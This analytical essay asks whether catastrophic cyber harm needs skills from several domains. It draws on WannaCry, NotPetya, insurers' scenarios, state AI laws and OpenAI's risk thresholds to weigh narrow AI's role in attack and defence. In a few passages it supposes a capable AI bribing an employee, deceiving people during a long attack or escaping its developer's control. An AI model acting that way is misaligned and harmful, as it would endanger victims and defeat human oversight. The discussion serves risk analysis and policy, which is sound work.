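People also seem to install important patches faster now. After attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched 80 percent of the servers within ten days and over 92 percent within 23. Halstead and Righetti warn that this was probably faster than usual, because attacks were already under way. They think users of common software now install 90 percent of patches within two weeks to three months. A worm released during that time could still find many targets.

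One estimate of the damage from present-day worms ranges from $10 billion to $150 billion, with the top as a rough upper limit. It comes with the caveat that it is hard to know how well current defences would work against a worm nobody has seen. The CrowdStrike outage is one reason for doubt. A faulty update to security software with deep access to millions of machines disabled them within 78 minutes, with no worm involved. An attacker who gained control of such an update system would not need to get past the defences on each machine.

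### Blackouts and payment systems

The largest published scenarios involve much more than a worm. Johansmeyer describes two that Lloyd's commissioned. In a 2015 study, a cyberattack blacks out much of the northeastern United States and costs $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In a 2023 study, an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. In the foreword to Pain's study, Jad Ariss, the Geneva Association's managing director, describes the target as a payment system.

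| Estimate | Loss | What it assumes | Is it a software-only worm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Paxson, 2004 | $52 billion to $103 billion | A worst-case network worm | Yes |
| Halstead and Righetti | About $100 billion | Worst-case versions of the 2017 worms | Yes |
| Lloyd's, 2019 | $85 billion to $193 billion | Ransomware that spreads by email and through company networks | Almost, but people must open the email |
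| Lloyd's, 2015 | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | A regional power blackout | No, it requires disrupting a power grid |
| Lloyd's, 2023 | $3.5 trillion over five years | An attack on a major payment system | No, it requires disrupting one crucial system |

A blackout attack might use only software, but its makers would also need to understand power equipment. The hackers who attacked Kyiv's grid had studied it for more than two years, yet they still made a basic mistake, and the outage lasted just over an hour. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) considers a cyberattack that cuts off power to tens of millions of people highly improbable. Kyiv is only one case, but it suggests that causing a long regional blackout is much harder than infecting a large number of office computers.

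The payments scenario depends less on the number of machines. If businesses everywhere rely on one payment system, disabling it can harm companies whose own computers still work, and they may have no other system ready to replace it. The $3.5 trillion is about 350 times the usual figure for NotPetya, though spread over five years it would be less than 1 percent of world output.

Johansmeyer doubts such predictions because they extrapolate so far from so little data. The same criticism applies, less strongly, to the $100 billion estimate for a worm.

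Smaller estimates exist for some of the same kinds of event. In *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, Eling reports on six US scenarios that he and his colleagues ran through a single economic model. Each scenario shuts down part of one or more industries, and the model tracks the losses to other industries that depend on them until every industry has recovered.

The largest loss was $62 billion, or about 0.3 percent of US GDP, from an attack on hospitals. That is about half the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The same attack could cost as little as $6 billion, depending mainly on how quickly the hospitals recovered. A simultaneous attack on several critical industries cost $24 billion to $47 billion.

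Eling's figures may be too low for some events. In his scenario, the failure of a major cloud provider costs at most $1.26 billion, while Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone $5.4 billion. Much of the gap may come from a difference in repair time, since a cloud provider can restore its service centrally, whereas technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. This difference would matter even more after an attack that also destroyed data.

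## Does catastrophic harm need more than one domain?

Published worst-case estimates of the damage from a software-only worm are around $100 billion. The scenarios that reach $1 trillion or more require an attacker to black out a region or disable a major payment system. WannaCry and NotPetya may therefore refute the claim that a catastrophe takes skills from several domains, depending on how the claim is worded and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

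### The strongest version of the claim

Vermeer, Bengio and colleagues, and the essay on defence-offence symmetry each support only part of the claim, so its strongest version is a reconstruction. It holds that every workable plan for a catastrophe includes steps from at least two separate fields, and that an attacker who can't manage one of those steps will fail however good they are at the others. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

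P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each *p* is the chance of completing one step. An attacker with superb software skills may have a *p₁* close to one. But if the plan also involves growing a pathogen and they have almost no chance of doing that, they have almost no chance overall.

On the attack side, Vermeer comes closest to arguing that catastrophic harm needs more than one domain. He lists four things that an AI would need, all of them together, to cause extinction, though smaller catastrophes may need less. Bengio and colleagues describe a chain through several domains, which is weaker support because one such example doesn't rule out a route through a single domain.

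OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, makes a related point about nuclear weapons. It cites physical barriers such as access to fissile material and specialised equipment, and an AI that knew all the relevant physics would still need to obtain the material.

OpenAI, though, holds that software attacks could cause severe harm on their own. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on the most serious risks, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, each area must offer a plausible way to cause severe harm "within the capability area". OpenAI also warns that an AI able to find and use exploits for all software "could lead to catastrophe", for example by hacking military or industrial systems. That example involves more than software, since the hackers who attacked Kyiv's power grid also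 had to understand the grid.

There is a good argument that very large harm needs more than one domain. A worm leaves people alive and most equipment intact, so people can disconnect computers, reinstall software and send patients to other hospitals. To make the damage last, the attacker would have to stop them, which might take physical force or large-scale deception. The argument is much weaker for harm that is over before anyone can respond. NotPetya spread through Maersk's network too fast for anyone to stop it, and rebuilding the computers could not bring back the lost business.

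Because the claim is about every workable plan, a single catastrophe caused by software alone would refute it.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe?

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has one of the lowest thresholds for catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines it as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

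New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms. The legislature changed the number of deaths, so older sources such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) list the earlier threshold of 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI models, as American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports.

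OpenAI uses two thresholds. To comply with the state laws, it counts risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident, and it notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophe differently. In that framework, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti treat the economic threshold as $100 billion, but "hundreds of billions" literally means at least about $200 billion.

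| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Financial harm | Does NotPetya, at $10 billion, reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansmeyer's list of cyber catastrophes | No minimum | $800 million, across many victims | Yes |
| California and New York law | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes, if lost business counts |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No, it caused at most a twentieth of this |
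| Vermeer's study | Human extinction | Not applicable | No |

The Preparedness Framework figures come from a version dated April 15, 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the figures may change.

If a catastrophe means at least $1 billion in harm, software attacks have apparently caused many. By Johansmeyer's figures, 22 of the 24 events on his list cost at least that much in 2025 dollars. Many of those figures are doubtful, and some of the events were email worms that relied on a little persuasion. But one purely software attack that cost that much is enough to disprove the claim that catastrophic harm needs more than one domain, and NotPetya very probably was one.

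California and New York count damage to property, including intangible property and so presumably data, but they may not count sales lost while computers were down. Merck and Mondelez together reported about $370 million in costs other than lost sales, while Maersk and FedEx did not separate lost sales from other costs. If only destroyed data and equipment count, NotPetya could fall on either side of $1 billion. The New York text, as published by the State Senate, excludes falls in share value, so the roughly 5 percent drop that Crosignani and colleagues found in victims' share prices would not count there.

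The state laws also cover the harm only if an AI model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a hacker used a model to write an exploit, built a worm around it and released the worm personally. The case Halstead and Righetti worry about most seems to fall outside this definition, even if the worm caused $10 billion in damage, because the model only helped and the clause about expert help doesn't include cyberattacks.

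OpenAI's two thresholds for financial harm differ by a factor of about 200, but the two documents describe the most dangerous cyber capability in almost the same way. Each describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Either OpenAI thinks such a model could cause harm at both levels, or the dollar figures had little influence on how it defined that capability.

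### Was software really enough in 2017?

A critic could object that neither attack was single-domain, because both drew on espionage and statecraft as well as software. Governments chose the targets, an intelligence agency made the exploit, and NotPetya's makers hacked the company that supplied a program most Ukrainian businesses used.

Much of this is a matter of organisation and resources. The NSA contributed about a year of work by analysts who specialised in software. North Korea and Russia could pay programmers and protect them from arrest. As far as Cisco Talos could reconstruct it, the attack on M.E.Doc also took place entirely over a network.

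The reconstruction has gaps. NotPetya's makers used an administrator's stolen password, and if they got it by tricking someone, they also relied on persuasion. An insider may also have taken the NSA's tools. However, WannaCry's makers could download the exploit without knowing an insider. The leak saved them software work that another team of analysts could have done.

Another reason WannaCry is the cleaner example is that the main skill it required apart from software was extortion, and its makers were terrible at it. Skills outside software affected their profits but not the damage.

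Large worms have not always required a state, since individual hackers released many of the earlier ones. A lone attacker now mainly needs more hacking skill rather than expertise in another field. The experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed broadly agreed that writing an elite exploit is much harder than the other tasks in making a worm, in many cases at least ten times harder.

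The critic could instead divide software into smaller domains, but then almost any serious attack would be cross-domain and the claim would be trivial. Finding a flaw, writing an exploit, stealing passwords and hiding a backdoor in someone else's program are different skills, and NotPetya's makers used several of them. The claim would also no longer be reassuring about narrow AI, because an AI built for hacking could plausibly learn all of these skills.

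### Billions of dollars and mass deaths

A better objection is that the attacks, though single-domain, were not catastrophes. Maersk stayed in business, and Ukraine's economy lost at most about half a percent of a year's output. Someone who reserves "catastrophe" for mass death or the collapse of a society can reasonably say that the 2017 attacks don't qualify.

One reply is that the attackers could have done much more damage with software skills alone. WannaCry could have been written without a kill switch, and NotPetya could have been made to search the internet for victims. Halstead and Righetti's worst-case estimate of about $100 billion is half the literal minimum in OpenAI's policy. That estimate is rough and could be wrong by a factor of two, so it remains unclear whether a software-only worm could reach the threshold. The claim that catastrophic harm needs more than one domain therefore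 hasn't been refuted at this level of harm, but it would be rash to rely on it.

The reply is much weaker for deaths. No software attack is known to have killed large numbers of people. The American research on ransomware estimated that attacks on 163 hospitals led to 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients, or a little under one for every two hospitals. At that rate, a worm would have to disable roughly 4,500 hospitals to kill 2,000 Medicare patients.

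This calculation probably overstates how many hospitals it would take. It counts only Medicare patients, and if a worm hit thousands of hospitals at once, patients would have fewer working ones to go to. But it also assumes that the worm would disrupt each hospital as badly as a targeted intruder does, which WannaCry did not. A software-only attack that killed thousands would still have to be far larger, or do far more harm to each hospital, than any so far. That seems possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

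Scholars have had a similar argument about cyber war. Johansmeyer reviews several sceptics, including Thomas Rid, who holds that cyber war will not happen, largely because it doesn't fit Clausewitz's classic account of war. This objection is mostly irrelevant to measuring harm, since a worm could ruin thousands of companies without being an act of war. Max Smeets's argument is more relevant. He calls cyber weapons short-lived, in contrast to Kalashnikov rifles from the early 1950s, which can still kill people.

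EternalBlue fits this description only partly. It became less useful for a worldwide worm as people installed Microsoft's patch, but intruders were still using it two years later. A short life also limits a worm less than it limits a weapon that an army wants to store, because a worm can do most of its damage in a day.

The lack of mass deaths so far is weak evidence that software alone can't cause them. Only two major worms have appeared since 2009, and neither seems to have been meant to kill anyone. States capable of such an attack have good reasons not to try, including the risk of a military response. The 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid is more informative because the hackers tried to damage equipment and failed despite long preparation. This supports the view that using access to office computers to cause lasting physical harm requires knowledge from another field, though one failure isn't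 enough to estimate how often other attackers would fail.

### What this implies for narrow AI in attack

Even if the worst catastrophes required skill in several domains, narrow AI would not necessarily be safe, because the AI would not have to supply all of those skills. A group that already had money, equipment and willing helpers might lack only a biologist, and a narrow AI that was excellent at biology could fill that gap.

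OpenAI's thresholds for biology and chemistry require safeguards once a model can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. The model doesn't also have to recruit accomplices or choose a target, which people can do themselves.

Even if catastrophic harm requires skills in more than one domain, narrow AI is safe only if nobody provides the skills it lacks. That assumption is fairly plausible for nuclear weapons, because governments guard the materials closely. It is much less plausible for worms, because everything except the exploit is fairly easy to get. An AI that only wrote elite exploits would provide the scarcest part, though its user would still need some skill to combine it with the other parts into a working worm.

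### What this implies for defence

If a catastrophic attack really is a chain, the formula is evidence against the symmetry thesis, which holds that a defending AI needs broadly the same capabilities as its attacker. Suppose a plan has four independent steps that must all succeed, each with a 50 percent chance. The plan then succeeds about 6 percent of the time. A defender with a single capability that cuts one step's chance to 5 percent reduces the plan's chance to about 0.6 percent.

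The two halves of the claim are in tension. The more an attack depends on a long series of steps that require different skills, the more a defender with narrow skills can achieve by blocking one step. And a defender who is good only at software can in principle stop an attack that uses only software.

Symmetry becomes more plausible if the attacker has several routes. A very capable AI that couldn't get past a company's software defences might bribe an employee instead, and a defender who knew only software would not stop the bribe. NotPetya shows this on a small scale, since it could spread with stolen passwords where the patch blocked its exploits. To stop such an attacker, a defender has to block a step that all the routes share or cover each route separately.

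Narrow measures did much to limit the harm in 2017, or could have. They include the March patch, the web address that Hutchins registered, the limits on administrators' access that might have spared most of Maersk's machines, and the offline copy of the company's directory. None of these required knowledge of shipping or medicine. An AI that only found flaws and wrote patches, or only watched for risky administrator logins, could have prevented much of the harm.

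But getting people to use such measures was often a management problem that required persuasion or orders. NHS Digital could not make trusts act on its alerts about the patch, and some hospital managers refused to reconnect to the internet, which was necessary for the kill switch to work. A better patch would not have helped the trusts that ignored the alerts.

Recovery depended even more on other fields. Ambulance crews took patients to other hospitals, and port authorities let Maersk's cargo move before the customs paperwork was ready. Researchers fighting Conficker needed diplomacy to win over domain registries around the world.

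Defence therefore spanned several domains, but no single defender had all the skills. Hutchins did not need to know how to divert an ambulance, and the port authorities did not need to understand malware. This suggests that a narrow AI could also help defend against such attacks, doing its part while people did the rest. A general AI might have an advantage if attacks came so quickly, or in so many places, that people could not coordinate. It might also be better at persuading a hospital manager to reconnect the network.

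### Would an AI that writes exploits be narrow?

An AI that wrote elite exploits and could do little else would be narrow, in the sense that all its abilities would belong to one domain, but it would still be dangerous. Halstead and Righetti estimate that if AI gave many moderately skilled hackers this ability, the extra damage from worms would plausibly amount to billions of dollars a year. A narrow AI could therefore contribute to a catastrophe by California's threshold.

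However, the best AI exploit writers so far have come from general training. Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Astra are both general-purpose models. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached it, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI says that, given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Even the small model in the Toronto worm was an ordinary language model with no extra training for hacking.

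It may not be a coincidence that AIs good at exploits have also been good at other tasks. Exploiting an unfamiliar program involves reading documentation, forming ideas about how the program behaves, testing them and recovering from mistakes. Those abilities are useful for many other tasks, so if they are necessary, an AI that is excellent at exploits and poor at everything else may be hard to build. But the evidence mostly reflects companies' choice to build and sell general models, which has given them less reason to find out how good a specialised one could be.

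A company could also let customers use a general model only for security work. That model would be narrow in what it is allowed to do, but not in what it could do if someone removed the restrictions. What it could do without them matters more for the risk of theft or misuse. The distinction makes little difference for an attack that needs only software, because the restrictions leave the dangerous ability available.

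OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold covers both specialist and general systems. A model can reach it by writing exploits for many well-protected systems, or by planning and carrying out a whole attack from a general instruction. A specialist could have the first ability. The second requires more planning and, in a long operation, may also involve deceiving people. OpenAI studies these skills separately, under long-range autonomy.

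California and New York, by contrast, wrote their laws for general models. Both laws apply to models trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. An AI truly specialised in writing exploits would not meet that description, so its developer would have no duties for it under either law, even if the exploits led to another NotPetya.
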